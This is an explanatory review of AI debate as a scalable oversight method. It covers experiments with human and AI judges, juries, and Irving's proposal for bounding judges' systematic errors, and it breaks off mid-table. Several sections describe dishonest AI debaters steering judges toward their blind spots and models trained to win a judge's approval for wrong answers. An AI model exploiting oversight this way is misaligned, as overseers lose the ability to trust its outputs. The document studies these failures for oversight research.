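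*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories but used stronger AI debaters. Debate helped both people and weaker AI models find the right answer. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael cautions in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, which made it unusually easy to exploit.

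The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a much wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. On the tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered the question on their own. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

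### Hidden and shared information

A judge who has not read the story can only guess, so without a debate she would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Each verified quotation gives her a fact she did not have. If a dishonest debater quotes a misleading line, the opponent can quote the next one, and the judge only has to read the two together. She doesn't need to reason as well as the debaters, because they can't invent evidence under the rules and each can supply what the other leaves out.

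When the judge can see the whole text, she learns nothing new from a quotation. The debaters can still point out what she has overlooked, but beyond that they have to improve her reasoning, and she may be unable to check theirs. She also has less to gain, since a judge who is already right 85 per cent of the time can improve by at most 15 percentage points. Debate can still help in such cases if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Elasky and colleagues found, but the gain is much less dependable.

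The official lacks information and also has to judge reasoning. She cannot read every page or examine the raw data, so a debater who points her to the footnote about 2009 helps her as a quotation helps a judge who hasn't read the story. But whether the report used a suitable statistical model is a matter of reasoning, and good results from debates about hidden stories are weak evidence that she would judge that dispute correctly.

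Even when judges cannot see the text the questions are about, part of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, whether or not the two sides answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were right on 65.7 per cent of the harder questions after a debate, 62.0 per cent after two separate consultancies for opposite answers, and 56.7 per cent after one consultancy.

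### Judges who know the AI's answer

In most of these experiments, researchers told each debater or consultant which answer to defend. But the official already knows the system's answer, because she has read the report's conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges who also knew the system's answer.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed the chat experiments of Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone or people alone. On factual exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

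That strategy can raise accuracy even if questioning the assistant exposes no mistakes. Suppose the assistant is right on 75 per cent of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20 per cent, spread evenly over the questions the assistant gets right and wrong. If she answers those herself and accepts the assistant's answers to the rest, she scores 80 per cent. With an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, she scores 96. Once the assistant correctly answers every question she can, her own answers no longer raise the score. The message counts are only indirect evidence that people used this strategy, since anyone would talk longer about a harder question. For questions about stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

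One study used questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that few participants could answer unaided. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, choosing between two possible answers after chatting with an AI model that was right on three of the four questions. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's direct answers.

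Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. They scored 73 per cent, against 69 for the others, a difference that may be due to chance. But an exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same with weak AI judges, though in their tests the opposing argument also made judges less accurate when the model was right. Across both groups in the Recchia experiment, participants correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model itself had switched to the right answer during the chat.

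Seven minutes per question may have been too little, so Recchia and colleagues next paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, at about 20 minutes a question. For each question, they first read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. They were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 74 per cent. Experts considered only about 40 per cent of the suggested points useful, which may be why the list did not help. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73 per cent. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

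Online research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a 15-dollar bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one. The official could make the same mistake by becoming surer of the report's central estimate after finding its citations accurate.

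Neither experiment tested a full debate, and in the 2026 version of their paper Recchia and colleagues write that their results are limited evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. The experiments do supply a demanding comparison. If the ministry's system is right 75 per cent of the time, so is an official who accepts every report, and a debate makes her more accurate only if it lifts her above that. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than people who only heard a modern frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen.

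### Judges and debaters with opinions

Judges may also have firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it. They judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the benefit was clearest among those who accepted the consensus. When people in that group began with a wrong answer and kept it, their confidence rose by 20.0 per cent after a consultancy and by 9.9 per cent after a debate.

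In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand.

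Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater can be sincere and wrong. If both debaters are copies of one model that mistakenly believes the bond purchases worked, the copy defending the report has an advantage because it is sincere and the critic has to argue against its own belief.

These questions had no agreed answers, so nobody could measure the judge's accuracy, but the experiment did reveal biases that would reduce it. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. When they spoke simultaneously, it chose the same side of a question in about 85 per cent of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing, so its own opinion probably decided many of them. Another model compared single arguments and rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant, so an official cannot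 assume that the better-written case is the one its author believes.

### An experiment with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined how often a debate corrects a mistaken judge and how often it misleads one who was right. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each.

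One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and later gave up because the idea was not viable. Each participant in the main debate condition judged one such pair:

1. The participant chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft.
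2. The participant chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which defended its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.
4. The participant chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

The researchers used the general question to set the starting accuracy near 50 per cent. They aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and where necessary dropped people at random from the larger group. They had written each false specific statement to fit the false general belief, and about 67 per cent of participants' specific choices matched their general ones. If 67 per cent of each half choose the matching statement, the half with true beliefs scores 67 per cent and the other half 33, for an average of 50.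 The starting scores therefore reflect how the researchers balanced the groups, not how much the public knows. Starting near 50 per cent leaves room for debate either to correct people or to mislead them.

The 507 participants took part in five arrangements, and the main debate result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 chose the true statement (41.3 per cent), and afterwards 53 did (57.6 per cent), with 19 people switching to the true statement and 4 switching away from it. In a separate group of 80 who heard from a single consultant instead, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

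Nearly five people switched to the true answer for every one who switched away from it, which is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the truth. The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing, because with only 92 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 67 per cent. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group and so had more mistakes to correct, which weakens the comparison between them. Their final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

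Accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent among people who began with a false general belief, and from 62 to 70 per cent among those who began with a true one. So misinformed judges were still wrong more often than right after the debate. If the official misunderstands how bond purchases work in general, a single debate about this report may not be enough to correct her.

Carro and colleagues also had 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a related one. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as people who were asked about the debated statement itself. They may therefore have learned something general from the debate, but their score is not clearly above chance.

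### Confidence as a sign of correctness

A ministry could decide to act only on verdicts that judges feel sure of. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of those with a stated confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0 per cent and left 27.6 per cent of the verdicts.

So confidence helps to sort verdicts, but a judge's stated confidence does not equal the chance that she is right. Judges were also overconfident in the debates about hidden stories, where Michael and colleagues found that those who were at least 95 per cent confident were right 88 per cent of the time. The ministry cannot use confidence to compare methods either. In the 2026 experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 with no gain in accuracy, while debate raised it from 58 to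 68.

### Several judges

Voting helps if judges are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 65 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35 per cent.

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues assembled 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. When every vote counted equally, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The two methods differ by only two groups after the debate, so there is little reason to prefer the weighted vote.

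The members' initial beliefs mattered far more. With weighted votes, groups in which most members began with a true general belief were right 86 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 44 per cent for the other groups. So it would not help the ministry much to add officials trained on the same mistaken textbook.

Group discussion did not make people more accurate. In another part of the experiment, people were right 63.0 per cent of the time after reading a debate and 62.2 per cent after talking it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A ministry with several judges could collect their votes without a meeting and lose little accuracy. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which may be due to chance.

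### AI models as judges

If verdicts are used as training rewards, AI models will have to give most of them. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges of the same debates. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so the larger models chose the true answer far more than 50 per cent of the time even before the debate.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
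|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer mistakes after the debate. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, did no better than random guessing afterwards. These are the only two statistically significant changes in the table. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was borderline (p = .068), meaning chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy also fell with a single consultant, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

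To study mistaken AI judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it for strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first of these instructions.

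Panels of AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than three, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, the only judge assigned a true belief gave up the right answer during discussion 26 per cent of the time, while the only judge assigned a false belief adopted the right answer 18 per cent of the time. This pattern was reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, and in mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

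Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. Their human judges lacked the facts and their AI judges mostly had them, so the contrast resembles the earlier one between hidden and shared texts. Even after a debate, the human judges were much less accurate than most of the AI judges were before one. On questions like these, an official would get more accurate answers by asking a good model directly, provided she could trust it to answer honestly.

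### Debaters who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two AI systems should be opponents. In their method, two models that have given different answers look for the premise or step on which they disagree (the crux), and either model may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gives the verdict.

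They tested this on 620 expert-level questions, keeping only those on which one model was right and the other wrong. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after this collaboration, 57.0 per cent after two separate consultancies, 49.2 per cent after a debate and 19.6 per cent without help.

Most of the rise from 19.6 to 49.2 per cent probably comes from narrowing the choice of answers rather than from the debate itself. The questions had several possible answers, but the debaters defended only two, one of which was always right, so choosing between those two at random would have scored about 50 per cent.

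The judge had little effect on the result for collaboration. The two models ended in agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Taking the first answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, though a user may not know which model is stronger.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and they say a dishonest model would be a problem for either method. An official who could safely assume good faith would have much less need to oversee the models. Collaboration's advantage also depended on the judge being weak. For one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better after collaboration, while stronger judges did about 3 points better after a debate.

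### Acting on one verdict

The table sets the main results side by side. In the first two rows, the starting figure is what guessing would score.

| Study | Judge | Task | Before or unaided | After debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Hidden stories | 50% | 84% | Consultancy, 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People | Hidden stories | 50% | 78% | Consultancy, 80% |
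| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | People | Law, medicine, Lojban | 55% | 73% (chat and arguments for both answers) | Chat only, 69%; model alone, 75% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | Consultancy, 51.3% before and 48.8% after |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Three people, weighted vote | Science and technology | 45.8% | 65.3% | Equal votes, 62.5% |
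| Carro and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.2 | Science and technology | 84.9% | 90.4% | None |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Science and technology | 85.3% | 79.0% | Consultancy, 84.4% before and 76.6% after |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Expert-level exams | 19.6% | 49.2% | Collaboration, 62.1% |

If acting on a wrong verdict would do the ministry four times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, acting is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. The 84 per cent from the human debates about stories and the 88 per cent for very confident judges would both be enough. If the harm were nine times the good, the ministry would need more than 90 per cent. Only GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have average scores above that, and all three models were already right in most cases before the debate.

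The scores of 57.6 and 65.3 per cent, and even the 74.0 per cent for confident judges, would not justify acting in either case. They show that debate, voting or a confidence threshold improved verdicts, which helps someone choosing between methods.

The system's own accuracy also matters. Suppose 75 per cent of its reports are right, and judges recognise right and wrong reports equally well. Approval from a judge who is right 84 per cent of the time raises the chance that a report is right from 75 to 94 per cent. Approval from one who is right 57.6 per cent of the time raises it only to 80 per cent. A report that the second judge rejects still has a 69 per cent chance of being right, so presuming her verdict correct would mean discarding a report that is probably right.

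## Whether judges' systematic errors can be bounded

A judge's average score, such as the 84 per cent from the debates about stories, doesn't show which questions she gets wrong. Some mistakes disappear if the ministry puts the same question to enough people, but others recur every time. A debater who learns what those are can win by exploiting them.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

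Suppose two ministries each ask 25 officials to rule separately on the same 1,000 questions, and every official is right 70 per cent of the time. In the first ministry, mistakes come from haste and tiredness, so each official has a 30 per cent chance of getting any question wrong, whatever the others do. A majority vote there gets fewer than 20 questions wrong on average. In the second, everyone learned statistics from the same textbook, and an error in it leads all 25 officials to the wrong answer on the same 300 questions, so the majority gets those 300 wrong too. One official's score would not be enough to tell which ministry they worked in.

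Most real errors lie somewhere in between, and on questions that most officials get wrong, a larger panel does worse.

The theory of debate can handle errors caused by haste and tiredness, because the full computation can consult the judge repeatedly. To handle an error the judge learned from a textbook, the computation would have to find other questions that avoid the error. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, calls this a lot to ask. He proposes starting with a computation that would be safe if the judge made only random errors, then adding an assumption about how many systematic errors she makes.

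### Letting the critic overrule the judge

The assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, which lists the possible questions and how often each comes up. Nobody has to know which questions the judge gets wrong. For example, if μ describes the questions officials faced last year and ε is 1 per cent, an official acting as judge would get at most one in a hundred of those questions wrong.

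Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, as before, but Bob gets a new power:

1. Bob sees the claim and chooses a rule R that marks some of the questions the judge might face.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, or in symbols Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate in the usual way.
4. If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob replaces her answer with any answer he likes. Her other answers stand.

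Irving states that when debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

This protects the official when Alice's claim is false and the assumption holds, because Bob can mark exactly the questions the official gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if the official made no systematic mistakes. But Bob may use this power dishonestly, so Alice must be able to defend a true claim even when he overrules the official's correct answers.

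For example, Alice might have three lines of evidence that the bond purchases cut unemployment, and need only two of them to win. Each depends on a different kind of judgement by the official, and each kind makes up 0.6 per cent of μ. If ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overrule one kind completely, and Alice wins with the other two. If ε is 2 per cent, he can overrule all three and she loses. With only one line of evidence, she would lose at either value of ε.

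Bob's rule has to cover every question the judge could face, so nobody could write it out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the claim. The organisers ask Cliff whether to reject each question, then reset him after every reply so he can't adjust his rule as the debate goes on. To check that he stays within his allowance, they draw questions from μ and count how many he rejects. This takes none of the official's time, because only Cliff has to answer.

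Cliff would still need to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considers building him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how, because the judge can get overlapping questions from different branches of the argument. Irving expects that something useful also holds for debaters with limited computing power, though he isn't confident.

### Which questions the error rate describes

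The distribution μ could describe the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warns that these may be very different. Voudouris (2026) explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that they can differ because debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

Suppose the ministry tests the official on 10,000 ordinary questions and she gets 100 wrong. Ninety of those mistakes concern whether a report may leave out an unusual year, a topic that came up only 120 times. Training on her verdicts leads debaters to exploit this weakness, and 70 per cent of their debates now end at such a question.

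| Kind of question | Her error rate | Share of ordinary questions | Share of questions in trained debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an unusual year | 75% | 1.2% | 70% |
| Everything else | 0.1% | 98.8% | 30% |
| **Her overall error rate** | | **1%** | **53%** |

The official is no worse at her job than before, but she is now wrong more often than right.

Bob's new power helps only if the organisers set his allowance carefully. If he may overrule the judge on 1 per cent of ordinary questions, he can overrule her on every question about unusual years that she would get wrong, since those make up 0.9 per cent. False claims can then no longer win through those errors. But he can also use the allowance to overrule her correct answers about unusual years, so an honest Alice can't safely rest her case on such an answer. If he may instead overrule 1 per cent of the questions in trained debates,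 he can correct only about one in 53 of the judge's errors.

The ministry does have one advantage, which is that the questions in trained debates are always available. Irving points out that anyone can run the debaters and record what they ask. An auditor who saw one topic rise from 1.2 to 70 per cent of the questions would know to test judges on it, and 60 questions on that topic with reliable answers would easily expose a 75 per cent error rate. That finding would cast doubt on every verdict that depended on such a question.

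Counting topics won't expose every weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which a side's presentation alone moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points in its favour, whether it was right or wrong.

### Measuring ε without an answer key

In a comment on Irving's essay, Wei Dai asks how anyone could set ε, since many questions people would want the judge to answer have no known answers.

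Irving offers two methods. The first is to judge some of the questions more carefully, for instance by giving them to a team with more expertise and time, and to see how often the ordinary judge differs. Suppose a team of economists re-examines 500 of the official's rulings and disagrees with 15. Her error rate is 3 per cent if the team is always right, but 5 per cent if she and the team share another ten mistakes, and the comparison can't distinguish these cases. Shared mistakes may be common in the work Irving has in mind. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, later wrote that alignment research involves many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

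The second method is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admits this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance the ministry can give Bob while the system still makes useful progress, but the official's real error rate could be higher than that.

Another commenter on the essay, RogerDearnaley, thinks theorists need a much more complex account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. An ε measured with rested officials in a quiet office might be far too low for officials listening to a skilled debater. There is little research on this. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls the cognitive and social properties of the judgements used in training "strikingly under-examined".

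### Overruling everything that matters

Wei Dai also offers an analogy for the protocol, in which the judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the judge's possible answers bear on that program. Bob can overrule all of them without using up his allowance, so Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge.

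The official's report looks vulnerable in the same way. The example with three lines of evidence favoured Alice, because it required Bob to overrule whole kinds of judgement. If he can instead overrule only the judgements on questions about this report, those questions may be one in a million of all that officials deal with, and an allowance of 1 per cent covers them all.

Irving's reply addresses ε but not the analogy. One could narrow μ to the questions that arise in debates about this report, so that Bob could overrule only one in a hundred of those. But the ministry would then have to assume that the official is right on 99 per cent of the questions that trained debaters choose to put to her, which is the assumption that failed in the table. The broader μ is, the easier it is to believe the assumption about the judge, but the harder Alice's task becomes. The protocol is useful only if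 some μ makes the assumption believable and the task feasible, and nobody has shown that one exists for questions like the official's.

### Questions nobody has considered before

More testing might not remove Wei Dai's earlier worry about the safety case sketch, that debaters will lead judges to unfamiliar kinds of question. Suppose a ministry adopted three policies, including bond purchases, and each was enough on its own to prevent a recession. Whether the bond purchases saved any jobs depends on what it means for one thing to cause another, and an official with a week to decide may confidently give a poor answer.

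People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which Wei Dai considers slow and fragile. People are prone to accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Wei Dai hopes humanity will still make progress if left to itself, but doubts the process can withstand much outside pressure.

Irving hopes for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those on which people are usually right. He also suggests formalising part of a subject, so that people would check a specification on familiar cases and software would then apply it to harder ones. Wei Dai objects that formal theories of rational choice and prediction looked good at first but later turned out to be flawed.

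Irving compares these philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a huge range. Wei Dai replies that an AI built to answer every physics question with Newton's laws would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries. Dai adds that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories hold.

Irving more modestly proposes that the system decline to rule on questions outside the range over which people have tested a theory. People often know that range even when they don't know what should replace the theory. Physicists, for example, knew the speeds and distances over which they had tested Newton's laws. A debate might therefore establish that a question lies outside the tested range much more easily than it could establish the answer.

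Suppose economists have tested their model of bond purchases only on programmes worth up to 30 per cent of national income, and the report recommends one worth 60 per cent. The critic can object without a better model, by pointing out that the programme is larger than any the model was tested on. The official can check this herself, and she then has no verdict to presume correct.

Declining questions outside the tested range works if people describe that range in the right terms. A programme worth 20 per cent might still be unlike any earlier one because foreign governments already hold most of the bonds, and nobody may have thought to record that. Declining also has a drawback, since the AI systems may know the better theory but people cannot use it. Irving accepts this as a limit on what the system can do for people. It would be ruinous if a rival gained a decisive advantage by ignoring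 the limit, though he thinks there is a chance of avoiding this. He gives Wei Dai's worries a lower probability than Wei Dai does, "but not that low".

### Several judges with the same blind spot

Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy for judges' errors, and voting did raise the accuracy of the human groups that Carro and colleagues assembled. A jury might therefore catch the official's mistakes if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. But if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

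Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. By a standard formula, n judges then carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and even a thousand are worth less than two and a half.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a model that makes the link to systematic error explicit. Each question has its own chance q that a judge gets it right, and q varies from question to question around the judges' average accuracy p. In this model,

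r = variance of q ÷ (p × (1 − p))

When r is near 1, nearly every question is one that all the judges get right or all get wrong, as in the ministry with the bad textbook. When r is 0, every question is equally hard and only chance separates the judges. For judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the model gives these results for a majority vote:

| Correlation of errors | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
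|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation (r) in juries made by asking one AI model the same question several times. The model had to pick the better of two answers, on questions designed to mislead. For models in the Qwen3 family, r was between 0.94 and 0.97, and for the MiniMax family it was between 0.66 and 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five.

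That model is a poor example of the benefits of voting in any case, because it was right less than half of the time. The stronger evidence comes from all the single-model juries. On the misleading questions, a formula that assumed independence differed from their actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the formula with r.

Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent, at least when every model had the same instructions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

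Discussion can make judges' errors even more alike. Carro and colleagues ran panels of three identical AI judges, in which judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54 and 5 per cent.

Better ways of counting votes don't bound errors that most judges share. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can distort an ordinary poll without limit, and proposes a method that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. If most of the judges learned the same mistake from flawed training data, the method would preserve that mistake and discount the few judges who had not learned it.

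A jury can do worse than one judge once debaters have found a weakness the jurors share. Suppose five officials replace the one in the earlier table, and each has an independent 75 per cent chance of error on any question about unusual years. On ordinary questions, their majority is wrong 1.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as a single official. On the questions in trained debates, the majority is wrong 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a single official. If each of the five were weak on a different topic, the majority would almost never be wrong, because debaters could exploit only one juror's weakness on any question. The ministry should therefore choose jurors with different weaknesses, but it can do this only for weaknesses it has discovered.

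The evidence that debaters present has the same problem, as with the five safety studies that all relied on one test. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* argues that a dishonest debater can supply linked evidence that the judge has no way to distinguish from independent evidence.

Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata have also written a paper on judge hacking, in which debaters exploit a judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that a jury must withstand the worst claims an adversary could find, not just do well on average. Carro's experiment could not test this, because the researchers assigned each debater a statement to defend. To test a jury properly, the ministry would have to let debaters search for false claims that most jurors accept.

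## Whether accuracy survives training and a widening gap in ability

Training routinely does that kind of search, so a judge's test score may soon be based on a kind of answer the model no longer gives. A more capable model can cause the same problem without being trained against that judge, if its mistakes are harder to see. The official therefore needs to know how long a judge's record remains a reliable guide to its accuracy.

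### The same judge, different answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested training without an opponent. Small language models answered school mathematics problems, judged their own answers and trained on those verdicts. Zhou hid the right answers from the models and used them only to check the results. Before training, the judge approved 72 per cent of answers, although only 21 per cent were right. After training, it approved 94 per cent, although only 20 per cent were right.

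In one run, the judge accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers before training and 91 per cent afterwards. It accepted about 96 per cent of right answers both times. Its approval therefore raised the odds that an answer was right by about half before training, but by less than a tenth afterwards.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by stopping the models from reasoning before they answered. When the models could reason, they were right about four times in five, and approvals exceeded right answers by only 9 to 13 percentage points. This excess cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on hard questions, where models make more mistakes.

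A different judge would not have caught most of the mistakes. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. They accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 44 per cent before training.

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the model's cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this judge could solve about 93 per cent of the problems itself. A judge who works independently and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong one no more often than she makes mistakes herself. If the official would be right on only 30 per cent of such questions, she could still accept up to 70 per cent of wrong answers.

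### Training with and without a critic

In debate, an opponent is supposed to supply what the judge lacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested whether this holds throughout training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model's verdicts serve as the rewards. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was never updated and could solve about 67 per cent of the problems. The model in training began slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

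In the first arrangement, Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on whether her final answer was right. The second added a critic, Bob, who wrote a short criticism of the solution before the judge ruled. The same model played Alice and Bob. The judge ruled eight times on each attempt, so if six rulings favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The team used the true answers only to score the results, except in a third arrangement that rewarded Alice for matching them.

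Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right.

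| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 69% | 0.69 |
| Alice has learned to win approval | 690 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Bob has learned to win rejections | 290 of 700 | 10 of 300 | 30% | 0.38 |

In the second row, Alice's reward has risen by 21 points although she gives no more right answers than before. Anyone who watched only the reward would think training was going well, but the fall in the MCC shows the problem. The MCC also falls in the third row, where the problem is the opposite and the judge has become too easy to turn against a sound solution.

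In the experiment without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training went on |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
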